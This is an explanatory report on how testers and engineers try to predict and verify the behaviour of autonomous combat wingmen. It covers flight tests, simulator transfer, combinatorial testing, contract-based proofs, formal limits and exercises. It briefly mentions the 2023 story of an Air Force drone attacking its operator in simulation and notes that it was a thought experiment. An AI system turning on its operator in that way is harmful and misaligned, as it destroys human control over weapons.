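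### An inappropriate turn

Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes flight tests from the autumn of 2025 in which a single keystroke changed the job from pilot to "something like a dog handler", much as Roff and Danks had proposed. On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the autonomy software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area on the map and work out which way to turn to stay there.

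The aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn" during a task that would have been easy for a human pilot or an ordinary autopilot. It was then commanded to fly a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision. An expert was on call throughout these tests.

*Search* doesn't explain what caused the turn, and one incident can't establish how often such things happen. But the incident does undermine the assumption that software will manage a task because people find it simple. *Search* adds that an agent trained to support ground troops from a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in an area of another shape. A human pilot would find the change of mission much harder than the change of shape.

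In a toy example, an agent patrols a square 40 kilometres on each side and has learned to fly straight to the next point it will inspect. A straight line between two points in a square never leaves the square, so this habit causes no violations however long the agent trains. Then controllers close the north-eastern quarter, which leaves an L-shaped area. The agent is 10 kilometres from the western edge and 35 from the southern edge, and it flies straight towards a point 35 kilometres from the western edge and 10 from the southern edge. Its route crosses about 7 kilometres of closed airspace, which takes 28 seconds at 250 metres per second. If the agent's task had changed from searching to bombing but the airspace had stayed square, the habit would still have caused no violations.

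Training can reduce this weakness. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) mentions CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically to encourage agents to learn skills that carry over. A developer could likewise train a wingman on thousands of randomly drawn patrol areas, but only after realising that the area's shape matters. A new mission can also bring new difficulties, such as timing the release of a weapon. Search presents the comparison between shape and mission as a possibility and gives no measurements, so developers would have to test it for each agent.

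### What else changes between settings

Sensor data can change even when the sensors stay the same. Search's earlier paper lists several ways this happens. Radar warning receivers can report threats that aren't there, and infrared trackers can lose a target when the sky offers too little contrast. An aircraft without satellite navigation may have to rely on its inertial system, whose position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After two hours at that rate, the error is about 3 kilometres, so a wingman that follows its boundary perfectly by its own calculations could be that far outside it.

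Radio links also vary, and the spacing example showed that a short delay can make a stable pair of aircraft unstable. Search adds that a busy commander can cause the same delays and gaps as a jammed link. An operator landing aircraft with a joystick can handle one at a time, while an operator managing patrols in fixed areas might handle hundreds. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may have time to instruct a wingman only once every five minutes. At 250 metres per second, the wingman covers 75 kilometres between instructions. A good record under a ground operator who watches one aircraft continuously is therefore weak evidence of how that aircraft will behave when a fighter pilot leaves it alone for five minutes.

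The enemy can change tactics during a single exercise, whereas simulated opponents often follow fixed rules, as they did in the work of Dantas and colleagues. A high win rate against such opponents is therefore evidence about only one narrow setting. New teammates also bring their own conventions, and coordination can break down as it did among the Hanabi agents. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions with other autonomous systems may be more likely when the software relies on machine learning.

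These changes can also occur together. A wingman that copes with a strangely shaped area, a drifting position estimate and a silent commander separately may have no record of handling all three at once.

### From simulator to aircraft: the X-62A

The best-known public test of moving tactics learned in a simulator to a real aircraft is Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2020, an AI agent flying a simulated F-16 won all five dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot, who was also in a simulator. But its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe (The Washington Times, 2024), so its perfect record came from an easier problem than the one it would face in the air.

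In December 2022 the programme moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from AI. Four organisations flew their algorithms on it against simulated adversaries, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot aboard. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team met no major issues but did find "some differences" from the simulations, which he considered normal when moving to live flight (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

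The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during a dogfight. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won, so the public record covers safety but not how well the AI fought.

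That safety record is impressive, but the setting was much simpler than combat because the agents did not have to find their opponent with sensors. The system gave them the other aircraft's state directly. Search's earlier paper estimates that this information might consist of fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every second. According to the same paper, the X-62A had not faced contested conditions, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat.

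Later flights have begun to fill these gaps. In 2026, AI agents on the X-62A flew 27 intercepts over eight flights using data from an infrared search-and-track pod (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a real T-38 jet trainer (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Unlike the dogfighting agents, these agents had to work with a sensor that can lose its target.

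DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet that engineers had fitted with an autonomy kit. This tests whether methods from a one-off research jet work on a standard aircraft, but flights by one aircraft can't show how several will interact. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant to extend the work to several agents with incomplete information, which is closer to a group of wingmen.

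### What an update resets

The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of 21 flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers changing the flight control laws overnight and flying the result the next morning. This was a sensible way to improve the software quickly, but it meant that the final version had flown far fewer than 21 times.

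Retraining a neural network to handle one situation may unintentionally change its behaviour in others, so the same update can improve a wingman's record in one setting and worsen it in another. For example, an update to the wingman in the table might halve its failure rate in unusual cases to 5 per cent but double its rate in routine cases to 0.2 per cent. Its overall failure rate would then fall from 4.1 to 2.1 per cent in the exercise but rise from 0.20 to 0.25 per cent in the test programme.

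The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. Another is that a model may respond very differently to a small change in its input. An ordinary bug can also spoil a well-trained agent, and Search remarks that even ten thousand years of perfect training data would not prevent that.

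The National Academies recommend an operational test, possibly in a realistic simulation, before the Air Force fields any substantial update to AI that performs safety-critical or mission-critical work. The committee expects the amount of retesting to depend on how much has changed, with later versions usually needing less. That is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Boids A and B differed only in one number in the avoidance rule, and that was enough to start a chase.

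Much of the evidence still applies after an update. If developers change only mission autonomy, tests of the airframe, engine and flight autonomy remain valid, as do measurements of a sensor's range. Failure rates for each type of case are more useful than an overall average, because developers can check the cases that the update was most likely to affect. Situations that the old version handled poorly are a good place to start testing the new one.

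Developers can also reuse recordings of past sorties by feeding the sensor data to the new software and comparing its choices with those of the old version. If every choice is the same, the old sortie remains good evidence. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the other aircraft would have reacted differently. From that point on, developers need a simulation or another flight. The National Academies therefore want aircraft to record data in a form that developers can use for retraining, and want developers to check each new model in both old and newly observed conditions.

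### When live flights match the virtual ones

Air Force officials report that their simulations have predicted flight behaviour well so far. Helfrich told the February 2026 panel that the CCA team takes small steps and demonstrates each one thousands of times in simulation before flying it. When Collins's software flew on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's on Anduril's, both behaved as the team had expected, as did the cockpit tablet when a pilot used it in an F-22. Helfrich concluded that people can build trust in a system in simulation before it flies.

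These matches are evidence that the simulation represented the aircraft, software and controls well enough for the tasks flown. The general reason to expect this, according to Dantas and colleagues, is that agents keep more of what they learned in simulation when the simulator closely reproduces the real aircraft and its equipment. Search's inappropriate turn doesn't contradict Helfrich, who was talking about flights some months later, by which time developers may have dealt with its cause.

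The differences that Hefron's team found on the X-62A don't contradict Helfrich either. A dogfight takes an aircraft close to its limits, where small errors in a simulation can matter a lot. Following a route or an operator's commands is less demanding, and in a CCA, the flight autonomy can correct small deviations before they affect the tactics.

When a simulator matches live flights, the match covers only the conditions in which people have compared the two. Suppose the wingman from the table fails in 10 per cent of unusual cases, but a simulator puts the figure at 0.1 per cent. Twenty live flights with the test programme's mix of cases would still have about a 96 per cent chance of producing no failures, so the simulator would look accurate. A simulator could also predict every turn of a single aircraft correctly and still misrepresent how an enemy, or another vendor's wingman, would respond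 to those turns.

Helfrich said the programme was gaining trust "piece by piece" and would gain more when the Experimental Operations Unit received the aircraft, and more again from large force exercises "in a couple of years". Helfrich did not claim that the early flights had settled such matters. The first CCAs left for Emerald Flag about nine months after these remarks.

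## Why can the outcome not simply be calculated beforehand?

Flights build trust slowly, so it would help if engineers could calculate what a group of wingmen will do before it takes off. The most obvious obstacle is the number of combinations, even though a copy of every wingman's software exists.

### Counting the combinations

Eight aircraft form 28 pairs, 56 groups of three, 70 groups of four and so on, for a total of 247 groups of two or more. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups of two or more. In general, *n* aircraft form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups, so each extra aircraft roughly doubles the number of groups.

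The aircraft in a group can also be doing different things. Suppose each is always in one of six modes, such as searching, jamming or returning to base. Eight aircraft then have 6⁸ = 1,679,616 joint states. A simulator that took one second to check each state could check them all in less than three weeks. Twenty aircraft have about 3.7 million billion joint states, and the same simulator would need about 116 million years.

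Even these figures are too low, because a mode leaves out position, speed, fuel and everything that happened earlier. If each of the eight aircraft could also be in any of ten zones, the total would rise to 168 trillion.

However, a system can have a large number of combinations and still be predictable. A pocket calculator can add 10 million billion different pairs of eight-digit numbers, and nobody has to test them all because engineers understand the rule it follows. Many of a fleet's combinations may also produce no new behaviour. Two wingmen that are far apart, share no data and don't need anything the other is using will behave as they would alone. The combinations that do produce new behaviour are the hard ones to predict, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are.

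### Testing a few factors at a time

Software testers faced this problem long before autonomous wingmen existed. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, imagined a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. They also asked how many conditions must combine to trigger a real failure. For example, two conditions must combine if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

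Most of the failures studied depended on only a few conditions. Testing every pair of settings could have revealed the fault in 97 per cent of 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to judge, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. An analysis of 329 error reports from a large NASA data system found a similar pattern.

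If failures need only a few conditions, a small set of tests can cover a lot, because each test tries many small combinations at once. This is called combinatorial testing. Suppose three aircraft can each search or jam. There are eight joint states, but four tests are enough to try every pair of modes on every pair of aircraft:

| Test | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | search | search | search |
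| **2** | search | jam | jam |
| **3** | jam | search | jam |
| **4** | jam | jam | search |

The saving grows with the size of the problem. For the device with 20 inputs, one tool covers all pairs of values in 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests might cover every combination of four. By the same rule of thumb, eight wingmen with six modes each would need about 100 tests to cover all pairs, instead of 1,679,616 to cover every combination.

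The US standards agency NIST calls the underlying pattern the "interaction rule". Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cites several studies in which testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but the agency stresses that this does not guarantee finding all defects.

Kuhn and colleagues reviewed the Remote Agent, which planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention and so somewhat resembles an autonomous wingman. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80 per cent of the flaws that led its planner to produce a wrong plan or none at all, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Wingmen from different vendors also interact through interfaces, so the lower figure may be the better guide, though it comes from a single system.

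Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for software whose failures depend on the order of events. Mission autonomy has both characteristics. A wingman that loses its data link and then receives a new command may act differently from one that receives the command first.

### Behaviour that needs a crowd

The four tests in the table never have all three aircraft jamming at once. If two jammers leave a shared radio channel usable but three overwhelm it, the group will pass every test and still fail when all three jam together.

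A fifth test would easily close that gap, but some failures depend on many more factors. In the earlier spacing example, wingmen that made small corrections could settle in groups of up to nine, so the failure appears only when at least ten are following the fighter at the same time. That is an interaction among ten factors, and NIST recommends covering interactions among up to six. If each of 20 aircraft is equally likely to be in any of six modes, only about one random test in 1,700 has ten or more of them in the following mode. A set of 100 such tests would have a 6 per cent chance of including one.

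The interaction rule may fail here because groups of wingmen differ from the programs that Kuhn and colleagues studied. An oven's power setting and timer do different jobs, and most of its other settings don't affect the fault. Wingmen in the same mode all do the same job, so effects too small to notice in a pair can add up in a larger group.

Thresholds also occur in other kinds of group. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) describes a robot swarm that organises itself only when it has at least 50 members, and notes that a swarm below its critical size can perform worse than if it had not tried to organise itself. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) describes rules under which a program can reach a certain state only if at least 16 copies are running together. Someone who tested every group of up to 15 copies would wrongly conclude that the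 state was unreachable.

Testers who suspect a threshold can treat the number of aircraft in each mode as a separate factor. Six extra tests, each with the whole group in one mode, would catch the simplest cases but miss a failure that needs, for example, six aircraft following and four relaying.

### Proving the parts and combining the proofs

Engineers can try to prove properties of one aircraft at a time instead of testing joint states, a method called compositional verification. They write a contract for each aircraft, with an assumption about the rest of the group and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. If each aircraft's assumption follows from the guarantees of the others, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole group.

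Suppose wingman A is guaranteed to stay between 20,000 and 22,000 feet as long as no other aircraft enters that block and forces it to dodge. Wingman B has the same guarantee for 23,000 to 25,000 feet. Each guarantee meets the condition on the other, so the two cannot collide, and nobody has to examine their joint behaviour. For eight aircraft with six modes each, this approach means checking 48 individual states instead of 1,679,616 joint ones.

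The argument looks circular, since A's proof relies on B and B's relies on A. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to agents that learn. The reasoning is sound for limits that no aircraft may ever cross, because until the first breach every aircraft has kept to its contract, so none has had cause to break it. It can fail when a contract requires something to happen eventually. If A must attack once B has jammed, and B must jam once A has attacked, both can satisfy their contracts by waiting for ever.

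*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) gives such a proof for simple robots. Starting from what each robot can sense and do locally, it proves that the robots never collide, that the swarm never splits up, and that it eventually forms the intended pattern. One condition is that a robot moves only while its neighbours are still, which jets cannot meet because they must keep moving to stay airborne.

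*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) comes closer to the problem of specialised wingmen. In one of its puzzles, a knight, a rook and a king, moving as in chess, must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each contract covers one step, such as pressing the blue plate, and sets a time limit and a minimum chance of success from the worst possible starting position. Any piece that can meet the contract may take the step, and during training the algorithm reassigned steps when the pieces it first chose did badly.

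Each step's minimum success rate applies to the worst starting position, so the minimums can be multiplied. A plan of six steps that each succeed at least 97 per cent of the time will succeed at least 83 per cent of the time. In three other cooperative tasks, the trained teams succeeded in every final evaluation.

The combined guarantee requires that the team carry out one step at a time and that agents not involved in a step can idle without affecting it. An air battle would break both conditions. Even an idle wingman takes up airspace and shows up on enemy radar. Klukas and Neary list relaxing both conditions as future work. They also note that they estimated success rates from trial runs, which do not certify the worst case.

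Contracts are most fragile when the rest of the group can change. If wingman B gets new software overnight, its old guarantee may no longer hold. A's proof would then rest on a false assumption, even though A itself has not changed. A teammate that keeps learning in service causes the same problem continually, and no contract covers the enemy's behaviour.

Closed software is a different obstacle because the Air Force cannot check a proof against code it cannot see. It can write a contract for a vendor's program and test whether the program seems to meet it. To go beyond testing, it would have to require the vendor to supply either the code or a proof about the exact version that will fly.

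A high score for meeting a contract can also mislead. *ScenicProver* (2025) extends contracts to systems with learned parts by calculating the probability that a contract holds. As is usual in logic, a run satisfies the contract if the guarantee is true or the assumption is false. Suppose jamming breaks the assumption in 30 flights out of 100, and the guarantee holds in 69 of the other 70. The contract then scores 99 per cent, because the 30 jammed flights count as satisfying it however the aircraft behaved.

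### What the formal limits rule out

Two mathematical results limit what any method of calculation can do, though it is easy to read too much into both. The first concerns checking whether a property holds for groups of every size. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986, in a three-page paper that Apt recalls in *Two three pages papers* (2012), that this problem is undecidable in general. No procedure can answer it correctly for every set of agent rules and every property.

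Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues explain in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that such results are usually proved by making the group act as a computer. One agent runs a program while the others store its numbers, for example by how many of them have their lights on. Larger groups can store larger numbers. Asking whether a group of any size will ever reach a certain state is then like asking whether a computer program will ever stop, and no procedure can answer that for every program.

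Simpler interactions can make the problem solvable. Some kinds of group have a cutoff, a size beyond which nothing new can happen, so the results of checking groups up to that size hold for larger groups too. When agents in a ring take turns by passing a plain token, the cutoff for many properties is between two and five. If each agent has six internal states and reacts only to whether at least one other agent is in a given state, checking groups of up to eight is enough. But if the agents can also react to whether all the others are in given states, the general problem becomes undecidable again.

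An air force needs an answer only for the number of wingmen it has. When that number is fixed and each aircraft has a finite number of states, a computer can in principle check every combination of states, though this may take far too long. Undecidability rules out only a single procedure that works for all possible software, so a proof about one particular program may still be easy, even for groups of any size. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents a technique for such proofs and illustrates it with a robot swarm of unknown size attacking a position defended by a robot cannon.

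The other result concerns planning. Suppose two wingmen each make five decisions, choosing from six actions each time, and each receives one of two possible signals between decisions. A complete plan for one wingman must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 6³¹ possible plans, or about 10²⁴. For the pair, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations of plans.

If both wingmen received the same signals, a planner could start with the last decision, find the best pair of actions for each situation, and work backwards. This method fails when they receive separate signals, because the best action for wingman A depends on what wingman B will do, which depends on signals that A has not received.

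*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that planning for two or more agents with separate partial views is NEXP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, time that may double with each small increase in the problem's size. It follows, without any unproven conjecture, that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Such methods exist for a single agent that can see everything.

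Their proof uses a puzzle in which two agents each see one position in an enormous grid and must choose a tile for it. A referee checks that the two tiles match if the positions are the same, and fit together if they are adjacent. Since neither agent knows the other's position, they can be sure of passing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire grid, and finding one is known to be very hard.

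This result concerns finding the best plan in the worst case, but a commander needs only a good plan for the case at hand. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) also divides these planning problems into types, some easier than others. The result does not make finished software hard to predict either, because anyone who has the software can run it.

People often predict what an expert will do by working out the best move. That method fails if nobody can calculate the best joint plan. Developers must then use approximations, and two vendors' approximations may differ. A reliable data link makes the planning problem easier by giving every aircraft the same picture, but jamming makes it harder again.

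### One mission and a thousand missions

Even with every aircraft's program and unlimited computing power, an analyst would need to know exactly how a mission begins to calculate its outcome. If an error in an aircraft's position doubles every ten seconds, an error of one metre grows to about a kilometre in 100 seconds. Measuring the position ten times more accurately delays this by only 33 seconds.

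Decisions can magnify errors even faster. If a wingman attacks the nearer of two targets, a one-metre error may change which target it picks, and its teammates' choices will then change too.

A toy rule, which no aircraft follows, shows what can still be predicted. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and keep only the part after the decimal point. Starting from 0.300, the rule gives 0.600, 0.200, 0.400 and 0.800, while 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816. After seven steps the two numbers are 0.400 and 0.528. Suppose a wingman attacks from the left if its number is below 0.5 after ten steps, and from the right otherwise. An analyst who knows only that the number started between 0.300 and 0.301 cannot tell which side the wingman will attack from, because ten doublings stretch that interval over the whole range. But if all starting points in the interval are equally likely, the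 analyst can still calculate that the wingman has a 51 per cent chance of attacking from the left.

Analysts can estimate frequencies for whole missions too. If they simulate 1,000 missions with small random differences and 730 succeed, the success rate in that simulation is probably between 70 and 76 per cent. This precision depends on the number of runs, not the number of joint states, so 1,000 runs are as informative for 20 aircraft as for eight. Pollsters likewise do not need a much larger sample for a larger country. The large number of joint states therefore does not prevent analysts from estimating how often common outcomes occur, but 1,000 runs have about a 90 per cent chance of missing an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 missions.

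An estimate of this kind is only as reliable as the simulation and the mix of cases it runs. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compared a simple simulation, a detailed one and real robots. In all three, the swarm broke a safety requirement about a fire exit, but the probability of a robot entering a restricted zone differed. More trials might have reduced the differences, but physical tests were too expensive to run many of them. The simulations revealed the problem but could not give a reliable figure for how often it would occur.

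Some statements hold however a mission unfolds. An analyst may not know where in its block a wingman will be in ten minutes, but still have a proof that it will not leave the block. That may be all the crew of another aircraft needs to know.

### Proofs written by machines

There is a good case that most of these obstacles are practical and shrinking fast. In the past, few engineers wrote proofs about software because the work took experts years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this. A language model may write an invalid proof, but a proof checker, a small program that engineers have also verified, rejects it and makes the model try again.

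Progress since then has been rapid. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reported that language models' success rate at verifying programs in the language Dafny rose from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. When the models had to write both the programs and the proofs of correctness, they succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny but only 27 per cent in Lean, another proof language.

By September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a project to do the same, which they expected to take years.

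A result about ordinary software followed the next month. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs concern compiled code, the form in which a program runs, so a vendor could in principle give the Air Force a compiled program and a proof about it while keeping the source code secret.

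If proofs become this easy to produce, developers could write new ones after every overnight update and for every new mix of aircraft. Some behaviour that is now surprising would become routine to predict.

However, a proof covers only what somebody has modelled. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees for the 123 libraries apply to specified ways of running them, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. A model of an air battle would also have to include weather, sensors, radio links and people. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can model unknown aspects of the environment, so designers have to rely on what they expect could happen.

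Engineers also have to state what they want to prove. This is easy for "the program does not crash", which means the same for every library, and for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. But Leahy and colleagues observe that the "reasonable" behaviour people expect of each other without spelling it out is very hard to turn into precise requirements. Even with a valid proof that the drone boat off California always tried to stay 80 metres from other objects, it could still have capsized the boat towing it.

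Proofs that are easy to produce would therefore help most with problems that somebody can describe, such as speed corrections that add up to too large a change or messages that overload a link. The Air Force could reasonably start asking vendors for such proofs now.

A proof does not need to model the enemy's plans, because it can allow for anything an enemy is physically able to do. It might show, for example, that no false radio signal can make two wingmen leave their altitude blocks. A guarantee that holds against every possible enemy has to be modest. Nobody can prove that a mission will always succeed, since some enemies would be strong enough to defeat it.

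## What can tests and large exercises establish?

A proof covers only what somebody has modelled, so an air force also has to fly its wingmen to learn what the models omit. Such flights have become much more common since 2025. Most of the flights made public involved a single wingman, and no air force has published measurements of how a group of wingmen behaved in a large force exercise.

### The flights so far

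In 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Valkyrie, an experimental uncrewed jet made by Kratos, is not one of the Air Force's two CCA types. Hodges says in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the flight reduced the pilots' workload and improved their situational awareness, but gives no figures for either. The team of two fighters and four wingmen is one of the largest in the public record.

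On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone, over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The Ghost Bat fired its missile in Australia that December.

In the summer of 2026, a Ghost Bat joined Valiant Shield, a large American-led exercise in the Pacific, several months before any CCA flew in a large force exercise. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that the Ghost Bat flew with an F-15EX fighter over the Philippine Sea, but that it is unclear whether the fighter's crew took control of it. The Experimental Operations Unit, which also tries out the CCAs, used the exercise to test the idea of rearming and refuelling a Ghost Bat at a forward site.

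The CCAs spent that period in smaller exercises. In July the unit flew multiple sorties from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, with crewed aircraft in the same local airspace. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) reports that the unit's commander, Jensen, wanted to operate the aircraft "outside of a traditional test environment". An earlier exercise with the YFQ-44A had refined the procedures for deploying and supporting it, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *edwards hosts collaborative combat aircraft exercise*. This work concerned logistics more than tactics, but an air force needs to launch and maintain its wingmen quickly to fly enough sorties to learn much about how they behave.

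Crewed fighters also flew beside both CCA types that summer, without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A. The aircraft's software carried them out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

Shield AI says its Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, adds that the aircraft used tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. This was the first public flight that could have revealed an interaction between CCAs, because a lone CCA has no other CCA to react to.

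Emerald Flag came next. Flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flying about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, according to Trevithick and Altman. Neither type can refuel in the air, so the flight gave some indication of their range. In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, had said the unit wanted CCAs to join older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power for the first time, and to demonstrate their whole chain of tasks live. He expected the event to be small. The unit hoped to build trust in the aircraft and to answer technical questions such as "does the radio work properly?"

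Four wingmen, two of each type, form six pairs, four of which are mixed. If each type carries the software it was first paired with, Collins's on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44, those four pairs also combine different vendors' software. Emerald Flag could then provide live evidence on whether separately developed wingmen work well together, if planners let them operate closely enough to affect each other.

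### No reports of emergent behaviour

No public account of these flights and exercises reports emergent behaviour, wanted or unwanted, except in the loose sense that includes any planned cooperation. The widely repeated 2023 story of a US Air Force drone attacking its operator in a simulation was a thought experiment, as the colonel who told it later explained.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing surprising has happened. Flights with one wingman could not have revealed an interaction between wingmen. Most accounts also come from air forces and manufacturers, which have more reason to announce a successful flight than a puzzling one. The public knows about the "inappropriate turn" in the autumn of 2025 because the pilot, Search, wrote about it the following year.

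No one has reported beneficial emergence either, such as a group of wingmen finding a tactic that its planners had not thought of. But an air force might keep such a tactic secret.

### From simulator to exercise

Testers usually start with a full simulation and then replace its parts with real ones. In software-in-the-loop testing, developers run the real mission autonomy on ordinary computers, connected to simulated aircraft. They can repeat a mission thousands of times, simulate crashes without losing real aircraft, and fly twenty wingmen together before twenty exist, so they can look for crowd effects early. If three aircraft each corrected 80 per cent of a shared error, as in the earlier spacing example, the growing swings would appear in the first run.

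Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the same software on the aircraft's own computers, connected to simulated surroundings, and can reveal timing problems. In the spacing example, two aircraft settled with fresh measurements but not with measurements one step old. If the flight computer is slower than the developers' machines, a pair that settled on those machines may begin to swing on the test bench. Anduril said its work on control from a fighter had gone through both kinds of test, and through tests on the aircraft itself, before the October flight.

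Pilots can then join from simulated cockpits, and their reactions are hard to model. The US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River, Maryland, is the best-known American simulator for this purpose. Pilots sit in cockpits inside domed screens and fly together against simulated air defences and enemy fighters. The F-35 programme needed it because live test ranges could not reproduce enough modern threats at once. In September 2023, F-35 pilots completed 64 scored trials there, which the programme had to finish before full-rate production. The simulator was ready years later than planned, and testers had to check it against flight data before its results could count.

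In March 2026, members of five American services took part in Virtual Black Flag, a week-long exercise at a simulation centre in St Louis. *The limit does not exist* (Conrad, 2026) describes it as a way to test objectives that live flights cannot achieve. Such an exercise can show how people use equipment under pressure, including whether a commander with several wingmen notices that two of them are working against each other.

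Flying a single aircraft introduces real air, weather, sensors and radio signals. Testers can split this step into smaller ones too. A YFQ-44A first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check how it handled. They then checked in a simulated environment that it followed an operator's commands to the weapon, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. After that, it fired its first missile, an AIM-120, at a digital target. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A has since done the same from its internal weapons bay. A digital target exists only as data, so these shots tested the release of the weapon and the commands behind it, but not whether a wingman could find a real aircraft that was trying to hide.

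Real aircraft can also fly with simulated teammates and enemies. The US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR, 2026) described a test with BQM-177As, jet drones that normally serve as targets. A virtual F/A-18 led the mission and sent the real drones to defend patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded as their mission required. Testers can surround a real aircraft with a large simulated battle without any risk of a mid-air collision. However, a simulated teammate has only the faults that somebody has put into it.

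When several real wingmen fly together, each has its own sensor errors and receives messages at slightly different times. Two of them may then mistake one target for two, which would not happen in a simulator that gave every aircraft the same perfect data. With a small team, testers can also add one aircraft at a time and look for a trend, like the one in the spacing example.

A large exercise adds people and equipment that the wingmen's developers did not choose. Other squadrons' radios crowd the same frequencies, tankers can arrive late, and crews who cannot give orders to the wingmen have to fly near them. The commander also has other tasks to manage. Maier argued that the greatest dangers in a system of systems lie at its interfaces, and Emerald Flag is well suited to finding problems there. *Emerald Flag returns, combines with Orange Flag* describes an earlier event in which testers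 analysed connections between air, land, sea, space and cyberspace on a partly live, partly virtual battlefield.

The later steps are more realistic, but they give testers less control. Testers cannot repeat a live mission exactly or face the aircraft with hundreds of real enemy missiles. When they see something strange in an exercise, they should therefore try to reproduce it in the simulator, where they can vary one condition at a time. If the behaviour does not appear there, the simulator lacks something important.

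### How much a clean record proves

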